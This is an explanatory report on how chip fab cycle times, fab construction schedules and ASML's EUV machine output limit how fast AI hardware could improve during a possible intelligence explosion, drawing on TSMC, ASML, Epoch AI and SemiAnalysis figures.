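# Chip factory and tool lead times as a limit on AI-accelerated hardware progress

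## What has to happen between a chip design and a working AI computer?

AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A handful of companies design accelerators, and nearly all of these companies have them made by a single manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), in factories called fabs.

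AI may widen the already large gap between the speeds of chip design and manufacturing. A chip design is a set of computer files, so an AI system that was good enough at engineering could in principle produce one very quickly. Making the chip requires a fab, a factory full of machines that take years to order, install and tune. People who study takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up its own development to far surpassing people, disagree about whether design or manufacturing would set the pace of hardware progress.

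Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an improved AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately, while hardware improvements "typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". If that's right, hardware gains would be gradual, because even excellent chip designs would have to wait for factories that can't take on new designs any faster than before.

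The opposing case is that hardware could improve greatly without new fabs, because every existing production line could switch to better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates making more chips from making better ones. More chips require new fabs, which take years. Better chips require changes inside existing fabs and then a new stock of chips, which Forethought estimates would take many months. It estimates that chips could improve roughly a hundredfold within the current paradigm. However, Forethought counts research at TSMC and at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, as part of chip technology. Some of the improvement would therefore need new manufacturing processes and tools, which have their own delays.

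### The production chain

Engineers at a company like Nvidia first decide what the chip should do and write a detailed model of its logic. They then use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout, simulating and checking the design throughout. They design for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 (also called 3 nanometre, or 3 nm), because the layout must follow rules supplied by the factory. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS, puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. After the finished design is sent for manufacturing, a step called tape-out, the delays are mostly physical.

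The next step is to make the masks. Each mask is a stencil for one layer of the chip's pattern, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. The fab then builds up the layers on a blank wafer (a silicon disc, usually 300 millimetres across). For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves bare. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only ASML sells. The rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older method with a longer wavelength. In a 2021 statement quoted by the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, says the wafer alone takes up to 1,400 steps.

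A finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, some of them defective. Fine probes test each copy, and the share that works is called the yield. The wafer is then cut into individual chips, and the good ones go on to packaging, which for most products means adding a protective case and connectors. An AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one unit. TSMC mainly uses a method called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The memory comes from other companies' fabs, mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The packaged units go through a final test at extreme temperatures and voltages. Technicians then mount them on boards, install the boards in servers, and put the servers in data centre racks.

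A shortage anywhere in this chain holds up the whole chain. Spare wafers, for example, don't help an AI company if there is no memory to put next to the processors. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers the three main bottlenecks: processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. Supplies of all three have been tight since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, memory was perhaps the worst bottleneck of the three in late 2025.

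### Three factors and their delays

One multiplication is enough to sort out most of the argument:

computing power added per year = wafers per year × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

Suppose TSMC processes 30% more AI wafers next year, yield and chip size stay the same, and the new chip performs twice as well as the old one. The computing power added next year would then be 1.3 (from the extra wafers) × 2 (from the new design) = 2.6 times the amount added this year.

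The total computing power of AI chips shipped grows both because more chips ship and because each chip is more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU must therefore have become about 1.2 times as powerful. Across the whole market, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that rate also held in the last few years, the number of chips grew by about the same factor, and the two contributed roughly equally.

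A different delay governs each factor:

| Factor | What has to happen for it to rise | Rough delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers per year | Companies build fabs and fill them with machines | Years |
| Working chips per wafer | Engineers find and remove the causes of defects | About 24 weeks for a new chip, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure |
| Performance per chip, same process | Designers produce a better chip, and it goes through the fab once | A year or more of design, then four to six months |
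| Performance per chip, new process | A manufacturer develops a new process node and fits out fabs for it | Years |

The counterclaim rests on the third row. The largest delay there is human design work, which AI might shorten, and the rest is months of manufacturing. A design that doubles performance also raises total output as much as doubling the world's AI wafer capacity would. The question is how many such doublings designers can find on a fixed process before they run out of improvements and face the delays in the fourth row.

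Doubling a chip's area can double its performance, but only half as many chips then fit on a wafer, so total performance stays the same. It may even fall, since a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A better design should therefore be measured by performance per wafer, which is the product of the identity's last two factors. Memory and packaging impose a further limit. When HBM is the scarce part, a chip that doubles performance but needs twice the HBM doesn't increase the total.

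### How long a wafer spends in the fab

Cycle time is the time from a wafer's first step in the fab to its last. The wafer goes through much the same steps for every layer, so engineers estimate cycle time by multiplying the number of mask layers by the days per layer.

*Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 trade-press article in Semiconductor Engineering that interviews the Berkeley operations researcher Robert Leachman, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer. EmbeddedRelated collected other published figures and considers that slightly optimistic. Most of those figures fall between 1 and 2 days, although one survey of fabs in 2010 found 2.5. TSMC has been much faster than average. McLellan (2016) reported in *Moore's Law Slowing?* that TSMC's goal was one day per layer and that it had already reached 0.6 on its 28, 20 and 16 nm processes. Those processes were simpler than today's, and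 the figure is a decade old, so 1 to 2 days is the safer range.

AI chips moved from the 4 nm node to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, according to TrendForce figures that Lapedus cites in *Foundryecosystem Report*. Seventy mask layers is a reasonable assumption for a 3 nm chip. EmbeddedRelated quotes counts from 60 layers at 14 and 10 nm to a projected 100 at 5 nm without EUV. EUV lowers the count because one exposure can replace several DUV exposures.

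At one to two days per layer, 70 layers take 70 to 140 days, or 10 to 20 weeks. The trade association gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, in the upper part of that range. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, suggested a similarly long time in October 2021, when he told investors that 3 nm production would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers would take so long to finish. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* reported the remark and put the previous node's cycle time at about three months and that of 3 nm well above it.

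According to the association, assembly, test and packaging can add another six weeks. Epoch AI assumes in its dataset that packaging and memory go into an accelerator about eight weeks before it is sold. A blank wafer thus takes about four to six months to become a finished accelerator.

The association calls this total the lead time, but EmbeddedRelated rightly objects that lead time runs from a customer's order to delivery, so it includes any wait for a free slot in the fab. In a shortage, that wait can be far longer than the manufacturing.

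Cycle time also delays output without capping it. A five-month cycle time delays a better chip by five months, but once the first wafers emerge, more follow every day at whatever rate the fab can run. For AI systems that design their own successors' chips, the delay recurs with every generation. If each generation had to wait for the finished chips of the last, these systems could put at most two or three generations a year through the fab, even if design took no time.

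### What rush lots can save

A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting behind other wafers for busy machines. On the SemiWiki forum, a poster called jms_embedded used published ratios of total time to processing time, between 3 and 5, to estimate that a layer needs only about 5 to 16 hours of processing, or about 15 to 47 days for 70 layers.

Fabs exploit this with rush lots, also called hot lots, which are batches of wafers that go to the front of every queue. A rush lot that never waited would finish in about 2 weeks where an ordinary lot takes 10, or in just under 7 weeks where an ordinary lot takes 20. Rushing can therefore save at most about 8 to 13 weeks, and real rush lots save less because they still wait sometimes.

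That saves a lot of time on the first samples of a new chip, which engineers need to find its faults. It doesn't help volume production, because rush lots delay the lots behind them, a line can take only a few at a time, and giving every lot priority would speed up none of them. Managers can shorten the queues for all wafers by starting fewer, but a buyer who wants more computing power would then get the new design sooner and receive fewer wafers.

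### The price-performance trend and what would break it

Judging whether hardware gains stay gradual requires a baseline, and the usual one is price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. It then fits an exponential curve to the results through the end of 2025. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its numerical precision doesn't count as a gain.

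Epoch AI finds slower progress over the longer record, with a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, across chip generations since the early 2010s. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a rule of thumb for Nvidia: performance triples or quadruples every two years while the price rises by half or doubles. That implies performance per dollar grows 22% to 63% a year, which is consistent with both rates.

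The research project AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in such a trend by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a technology makes all at once. If the threshold is ten years, the jump must equal the yearly growth factor raised to the tenth power. At 35% a year, a little above the long-run rate, that is 1.35 to the tenth power, or about 20 times. The long-run rate gives 16 times, and the 49% rate since 2023 gives 54 times.

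Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016. A trend break equal to ten years of progress at the recent rate would mean a larger gain than that in a single product generation.

The choice of baseline can make ordinary progress look like a discontinuity. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. That gain equals about eleven years of progress at the 6% rate, but only a little over two at the long-run rate of 32% a year. AI chips improve in steps because new products arrive in generations, so a fair test needs a baseline that spans several of them.

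Prices can also mislead. If Nvidia cut its margins, price-performance would rise sharply with no change in any fab. In a shortage, Nvidia could charge more for a better chip, which would hide a real advance. The rate of progress also depends on how performance is measured. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

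If Forethought's hundredfold improvement arrived in one step, it would equal about 15 years of progress at 35% a year, or between 11 and 12 years at 49%. If it were spread over five years, chips would improve by a factor of 2.5 each year. That is about three times the usual pace at the 35% rate, which would be a dramatic acceleration, but with no sudden ten-year jump.

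## How long does it take to build a fab and bring it to full output?

A new fab usually takes three to five years to reach full output. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts on 16 April 2026 that building a fab takes two to three years and that the ramp from first output to full volume takes another one to two (TSMC transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

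Wei had a motive to stress the delay, since analysts were asking him why TSMC couldn't satisfy its customers and what he thought of a possible new competitor. But other figures are close to his. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says its fabs take three to five years to complete. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two to four years for construction alone.

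### The stages, and which of them can overlap

The company first needs a site. Fabs can use around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and they need ground that barely vibrates, so few plots qualify. Once the company has its permits, builders put up the shell, meaning the structure and its main utilities. They turn part of it into a cleanroom, a hall where filtered air at raised pressure keeps dust out. Then they lay the pipes and cables for gases, pure water and power to where each machine will stand. The machines, which the industry calls tools, go in next. Engineers connect and calibrate them, then qualify them, which means proving that they perform to specification.

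Building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, told an industry symposium, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. He said such a fab can hold 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or about 100,000 connections in total. If 6,000 people (Intel's figure for one fab) each worked 2,000 hours a year, construction would take about 2.5 to 3.3 years. An owner willing to spend more could hire more people to finish sooner, up to the point where they get in each other's way.

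Good data on the individual stages are scarce. The middle three rows below are rough figures combined from two vendors' guides, Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* and iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*. The last row combines Supplyics' 6 to 12 months with Wei's one to two years.

| Stage | Rough duration | What has to come first |
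| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and permits | Months to years, depending on the country | A decision to build |
| Shell | 12 to 18 months | Permits and foundation drawings |
| Cleanroom, pipes and cables | 6 to 12 months | An enclosed shell |
| Tool installation and qualification | 6 to 15 months | A clean room with tested connections |
| Ramp | 6 to 24 months | Working tools and a working process |

The middle three stages would take 24 to 45 months if done one after another. The fabs in VerWey's data took 22 months on average from the start of construction to the start of production. Many of those fabs were simpler than today's, but builders must also have run stages in parallel to finish that quickly.

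Fab builders save time partly by ordering materials early. Many fab materials have had lead times of over a year, according to Bechtel's *accelerating semiconductor fab construction*, and buyers may have to order them before the early engineering is complete. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* describes how contractors can start on the foundations while designers are still drawing the floors above. In *closing the loop integrating design construction in semiconductor manufacturing*, the construction firm JE Dunn describes workers fixing pipes to racks off site and then installing each rack as one piece.

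Other waits are harder to remove. The connection points must pass their quality checks before any tool goes in. Builders also test the fab's systems under load and measure conditions in the cleanroom before hooking up the tools, according to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*. The pipework depends on where each tool will stand, so Featherstone, a vice-president at JE Dunn, recommends planning the whole project backwards from tool installation. Toolmakers can build their machines while the shell goes up if the customer orders in time, but EUV machines have long delivery times.

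The ramp is slow because engineers raise the yield by repeatedly changing a step and checking whether more chips work. If they had to wait the full cycle time of 10 to 20 weeks to see the result of each change, they could complete only two to five rounds a year. Rush lots and measurements partway through the process shorten the wait.

### How countries compare

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years.

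| Region | Average, 1990–2020 (days) | 2010–2020 only, where VerWey gives it (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 584 | |
| South Korea | 620 | |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States alone) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | |

An American fab took 665 days to build in the 1990s, about as long as a Taiwanese fab takes now. By the 2010s, it took 918 days. Over the same period, the number of new fab projects per decade fell from 55 to 22 in the United States and rose from 14 to 95 in China.

 

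VerWey left out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer. The sample also includes only fabs that had started production by December 2020, which excludes slow projects from the last years of the decade. The true averages for the 2010s are therefore probably somewhat longer. Some of the delay is commercial. Tool installation makes up about half the cost of a fab, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so companies sometimes leave a finished shell empty while demand is weak, but they would install the tools sooner in a boom.

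Blaschitz's newer figures show a wider gap than VerWey's figures for the 2010s, in which American fabs took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones. Blaschitz said that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design to the first wafers, and compared this with one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months. That figure comes from a single fast project and may not include permits and design, so his claim that building in the West takes twice as long could be an overstatement.

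### Why the same building takes longer in the United States

VerWey puts much of the blame on permits. A 2017 White House report found that permits under the Clean Air Act could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Full federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years across all kinds of projects, although a fab needs one only if the government's involvement counts as a "major federal action". CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* explains that state and local governments issue most of the other environmental permits, and each has its own procedure. Singapore, by contrast, offers chipmakers plots that already have power and roads, and even finished buildings. When Micron first considered a fab in Taiwan, the investment authority there helped it acquire land and sped up the paperwork.

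Permits can't explain most of the gap in VerWey's own data, however, because VerWey counts from the start of construction. Any wait for permission to break ground comes on top of the 918 days. Permits can still slow a project after construction starts. A flexible air permit for a fab in Oregon let Intel make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without seeking new approval each time, which saved it hundreds of business days.

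Blaschitz's main explanation is experience. Taiwanese construction drawings leave out about half of what a Western drawing includes, he said, because the contractors do this work every day and don't need the detail. Taiwan's fabs are also close together on one island, so the same crews and suppliers can move from one job to the next. VerWey counted only 27 fabs built on new sites in Taiwan in the 2010s, against 22 in the United States, which seems to weaken this explanation, but the count omits expansions. Fab size doesn't explain the gap, because Taiwan's fabs that could process 100,000 wafers a month still took only 731 days, and none of the American projects in the data were that large.

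### TSMC in Arizona and Tainan

TSMC has now gone through the process of building a fab in the US twice. It announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. It later postponed production by a year. TrendForce reported this delay along with similar ones at Intel's Ohio site and Samsung's Texas site. TSMC then made up some of the lost time and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and three and a half years after construction began.

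The second Arizona fab is on a similar schedule. TSMC announced it in December 2022 for production in 2026 and later postponed it to 2028. By April 2026 the building was complete, and Wei expected volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. In October he said that workers were installing tools and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. That is at most a few months earlier than the April schedule.

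This case gives a useful lower limit on the time from a finished building to volume production. In April 2026, TSMC had the finished building, plenty of cash, and customers who wanted every wafer it could make, and it still expected to need at least 15 more months.

A company could therefore respond faster to a surge in demand by keeping finished shells ready. VerWey puts the shell at 20% to 40% of a new fab's total cost, so this would be expensive but possible. If Arizona is typical and tools are available, the wait for first production would fall from two or three years to a little over one. When an analyst asked Wei in April whether TSMC would build cleanroom space first, he said only that it was speeding up both cleanroom construction and tool purchases.

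TSMC's schedules in Taiwan look much faster than Wei's two to three years. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. But TSMC may have begun work on that fab before announcing it. In April 2026 it had announced another Tainan fab for the first half of 2027, just 9 to 14 months ahead, and it could hardly have started that one from bare ground. The site of the extra fab is also in an existing cluster of TSMC fabs, with staff and suppliers close by. The Tainan dates are good evidence that TSMC can add capacity quickly where it has prepared the site, but they don't show how long a fab takes from the beginning.

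### The fabs already on the way

TSMC starts new fabs long before it finishes earlier ones. In July 2026, it said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was building 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. It also raised its investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, and TSMC's C.C. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more fabs. Its second fab in Japan should start making 3 nm chips in 2028.

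In October Wei said five or six fabs were planned abroad. Together with the 13 in Taiwan, that makes 18 or 19, which fits the figure in 张's transcript of nearly 20 fabs under construction. But the summary above the transcript gives nearly 25 projects.

Construction time, like cycle time, delays output but doesn't cap it, since TSMC can process more wafers every year as long as it keeps opening fabs. The delay matters when demand rises faster than chipmakers expected. Suppose AI progress suddenly made computing power far more valuable in January 2027, and chipmakers started building extra fabs that month. By Wei's figures, those fabs would reach full output between early 2030 and early 2032. Until then, any additional wafers would have to come from fabs already under construction or from existing lines, some of which TSMC is converting to newer processes.

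### Terafab

Elon Musk is trying to enter the industry on a much larger scale. By April 2026 he had announced Terafab, a chip complex that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. The plan is for 100 million square feet, with chipmaking and advanced packaging under one roof, according to KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026). Shaw (2026), in *Elon Musk Terafab Construction Plan advances with 100 million square feet*, reported a 2027 target for starting production.

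Wei was answering an analyst's question about this project when he said "no shortcuts." He said that he did not underestimate his competitors, but that a newcomer would face the same building and ramp times as everyone else.

The firm commitments are much smaller than the plan. The first phase involves more than $16.8 billion of investment, and Texas has offered a $30 million grant (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). A single large modern fab costs over $20 billion, according to Blaschitz. Intel joined in April to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. But a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator leaves specific projects, timelines and spending to later negotiations, so the 2027 goal looks tentative.

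It isn't clear when construction of SpaceX's TeraFab began. KTRH reported in August that Musk had broken ground. On 3 December, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported the same thing. By then, SpaceX had filed permits and its construction window was opening. On 1 December, *SpaceX TeraFab project brings growth to Navasota and Grimes County* (Graves, 2026) described residents' worries about whether local roads and housing could cope.

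Terafab would have 393 days to start production before the end of 2027, counting from 3 December 2026, or 505 days counting from KTRH's report in August. Japan, the fastest region in VerWey's data, averaged 584 days. Musk's companies might technically meet the goal by running a few wafers through a small first line, but volume production in 2027 would be faster than any regional average in that data. At the American average for the 2010s, a December 2026 start would lead to first production in June 2029.

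Musk has also been talking to TSMC, the company with the most experience of the work, and confirmed the discussions on 3 October. On 7 October he said that his own companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* that Wei publicly acknowledged the talks for the first time on 15 October, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any resulting fab.

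A deal could save time if TSMC moved its tools and engineers into a shell that Musk's companies had already paid for. TSMC would still have to install and qualify the tools, which is taking it more than a year in Arizona.

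## How fast can EUV machines be made?

Terafab, like every other fab for advanced chips, will need EUV machines from ASML. ASML expects to ship only about 70 in 2026. In July, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that its expansion plans already accounted for Terafab (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). Three months later, ASML said those plans wouldn't meet customer demand in 2027 or 2028. Patel had predicted in March that by 2028 or 2029 the supply of EUV machines would limit AI computing more than power, data centres or anything else in the chip industry.

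### How the machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best DUV machines, so it can print much finer patterns. Almost everything absorbs it, including glass and air. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

To make EUV light, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the bead into the right shape, and the third is powerful enough to make the tin give off the light. Mirrors direct this light to the mask, which reflects it in the chip's pattern, and more mirrors direct the pattern onto the wafer.

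The machine prints one rectangle of the wafer at a time, at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and a wafer has room for dozens. The mask and the wafer each sit on a moving platform called a stage. During an exposure the two stages move in opposite directions so that the light sweeps across the mask's whole pattern, and then the wafer shifts to the next rectangle. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Even so, each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so each moving part can contribute less than one nanometre of error.

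### Why each part is slow to multiply

The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and mirrors come from Europe. Each has its own chain of specialised suppliers. ASML counts 5,100 suppliers in its *2025 Annual Report*, and Patel says there are more than 10,000 including the suppliers' own suppliers.

The mirrors, made by the German optics company Zeiss, may be the hardest part to speed up. Each has many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or the curve can spoil the image. Patel recalls that a machine needs about 18 mirrors, so making 70 machines a year takes roughly 1,300, a volume closer to craft work than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and training more would take a long time.

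Suppliers' caution makes the delays worse. Chip companies have been through many booms and busts, and a supplier that expands for a boom that doesn't come is left with an expensive empty factory. According to Patel, Nvidia plans for somewhat less computing than AI companies want, and some firms further down the supply chain plan for half.

ASML underestimated demand for immersion DUV machines, its most advanced DUV type, and in 2025 had Zeiss prepare optics for far too few of them. Dassen told analysts in July 2026 that this had made output weak in the first half of the year, according to Statement Dog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML expected to make up much of the lost output in the second half, but its total for the year would still be no higher than in 2025.

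### From order to working machine

ASML assembles each EUV machine near Eindhoven, takes it apart and flies it to the customer in several planes. Technicians then put it back together in the fab and test it again. Patel says this takes "many, many months".

In 2026 the wait for a production slot was even longer. By mid-July, customers had ordered nearly all the EUV machines that ASML planned to make in 2027 and many of those planned for 2028. A company that ordered then without a reserved slot would probably have waited at least 17 months, until 2028, for delivery. If reassembly and testing took another six months, the machine would have been ready about two years after the order.

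An EUV machine takes no longer to arrive than the fab takes to build, so a chipmaker that orders its machines when construction begins may lose little time. The bigger problem is how many machines ASML can make each year, since a company that orders early takes a production slot that another company wanted.

### ASML's output and plans

ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The figures for 2026 onward are ASML's plans, shown alongside Patel's March forecast.

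| Year | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Patel's EUV forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 44 | 129 | |
| 2025 | 48 | 131 | |
| 2026 | About 65, plus 4 or 5 High-NA | About 130 | About 70 |
| 2027 | About 85, plus any High-NA | About 170 | About 80 |
| 2028 | About 110 under study, plus any High-NA | About 220 under study | |
| 2030 | | | Just over 100 |

High-NA machines are a newer and sharper type of EUV machine. The 2024 and 2025 totals include them.

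ASML (2026) planned 30% more capacity for 2027 but was only "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Sterling and Vifflin described the July plan less cautiously, as a 30% increase in each of the next two years.

By October customers had raised their forecasts again. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML began looking for ways to expand capacity beyond the 30% increase for 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

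Still, ASML has expanded faster than the difficulty of building the machines would suggest. Its EUV output grew by only 9% in 2025, but will grow by about 45% in 2026 if ASML meets its target. In March, Patel thought that even with a very aggressive expansion, ASML would make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. If ASML makes 110 in 2028, it will pass that figure two years early.

Fouquet said the increases planned in July need no new buildings (*ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, transcribed by Benzinga, 2026). ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the cabins where it assembles machines for sale, and it is cutting the time each machine spends in assembly. ASML and its suppliers are also making fuller use of earlier investments in the parts that take longest to make.

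ASML can free only so much space this way. It started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, but unless the campus is built much faster than a fab, it won't add space in 2027 and will perhaps add little in 2028.

Wafer capacity is also growing faster than the number of machines, because newer models work faster. The NXE:3800, which made up most of ASML's standard EUV sales in 2025, is rated at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML expects to sell almost none of the older model after 2026. Dassen said the machines shipped in 2027 would therefore add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026, with only 30% more machines.

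### How much AI computing could the machines support?

Patel used these numbers to estimate the most AI hardware that could be built, measured in gigawatts of data centre power. He started with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell: about 55,000 made on a 3 nm process, 6,000 on a 5 nm process and 170,000 for memory.

Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. Patel puts the total at roughly 2 million once the other wafers are included, so those must average about five exposures each. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

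75 wafers × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures per machine per year

2 million ÷ 590,000 = about 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected ASML's shipments to bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year. For comparison, he expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

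This is a rough calculation, and Patel presented it as one. It counts machines delivered during 2030 as if they had worked all year. Without the last 100 machines, the figure falls to about 170 gigawatts.

ASML's newer plans raise the ceiling again, but not by much. Suppose chipmakers started 2026 with 275 machines and ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 over three years, then stays at 110 a year. The total in 2030 would be about 755, enough for 215 gigawatts by Patel's method. If ASML instead kept increasing shipments by 30% a year, it would ship about 185 machines in 2030, far more than Patel expected. The total would be about 860 machines and the ceiling about 245 gigawatts, only 23% above Patel's figure. Most of the machines in use in 2030 will have shipped in earlier years, so even a large jump in ASML's output takes years to change the total much.

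Speed matters more. For simplicity, Patel assumed that machines wouldn't get faster, and his figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the newest machines' rated speed. Fabs don't reach the rated speed, partly because they often expose wafers to more light than the rating assumes, and many of their machines are older. But the average machine will probably be somewhat faster by 2030. If it were 50% faster, 700 machines could support about 310 gigawatts.

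The share of machines used to make AI chips matters at least as much. The table uses Patel's figure of 700 machines and the unrounded 3.4 machines per gigawatt.

| Share of EUV machines making AI chips | Gigawatts a year at 75 wafers an hour | Gigawatts a year with 50% more speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 207 | 310 |
| 75% | 155 | 233 |
| 50% | 103 | 155 |
| 25% | 52 | 78 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. At Patel's speed, that would take a quarter of the world's EUV machines.

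It isn't clear how much of the capacity AI already uses. Patel says phone and PC makers have little capacity left to give up. Yet at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts he expected in the United States in 2026 would need only about 70 machines, or roughly a quarter of those in fabs at the start of the year. This estimate leaves out data centres in other countries, and many of the chips were Blackwells, which use an older process and probably need a different number of exposures. Still, the estimate suggests that AI companies could take over much more capacity if they were willing to outbid everyone else.

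Data centre buyers could afford to pay more for EUV machines. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs around $50 billion. Doubling the price of an EUV machine would therefore add only 2 or 3% to the cost of the data centre, if ASML's customers passed on exactly the extra cost. Higher prices alone won't produce trained mirror-makers by next year, but they would give suppliers more reason to start training them.

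The number of exposures per gigawatt could also rise. Memory makers are using EUV for more layers in their newer chips, and Fouquet said advanced processors need more lithography too. If a gigawatt took 2.5 million exposures instead of 2 million, Patel's ceiling would fall by a fifth.

### A ceiling in gigawatts is not a ceiling in computation

A gigawatt measures electrical power, so an estimate in gigawatts leaves out improvements in computing per watt. If Nvidia redesigned a chip to do twice as many calculations with the same power, wafer area and exposures, the 700 machines would still support about 200 gigawatts of chips a year, but those chips would do twice as much computing.

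A ceiling measured in gigawatts can even fall when chips improve. If a redesign halved a chip's power use and changed nothing else, each gigawatt would need twice as many chips and therefore twice as many exposures. The ceiling would halve to 100 gigawatts, although the fabs would produce the same amount of computing power as before.

The limit is therefore better expressed as a number of exposures. Under Patel's assumptions, 700 machines can make about 410 million exposures a year. A design that doubled performance per wafer, with no extra exposures or memory, would have the same effect as adding another 700 machines, which would take ASML more than six years to build at 110 a year.

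### Speeding up machines that are already in fabs

ASML can also increase supply by upgrading machines it has already sold. It offers upgrades for every version of its standard EUV and immersion DUV machines. Fouquet said customers were asking for more upgrades because they wanted more output from fabs that had no room for new machines.

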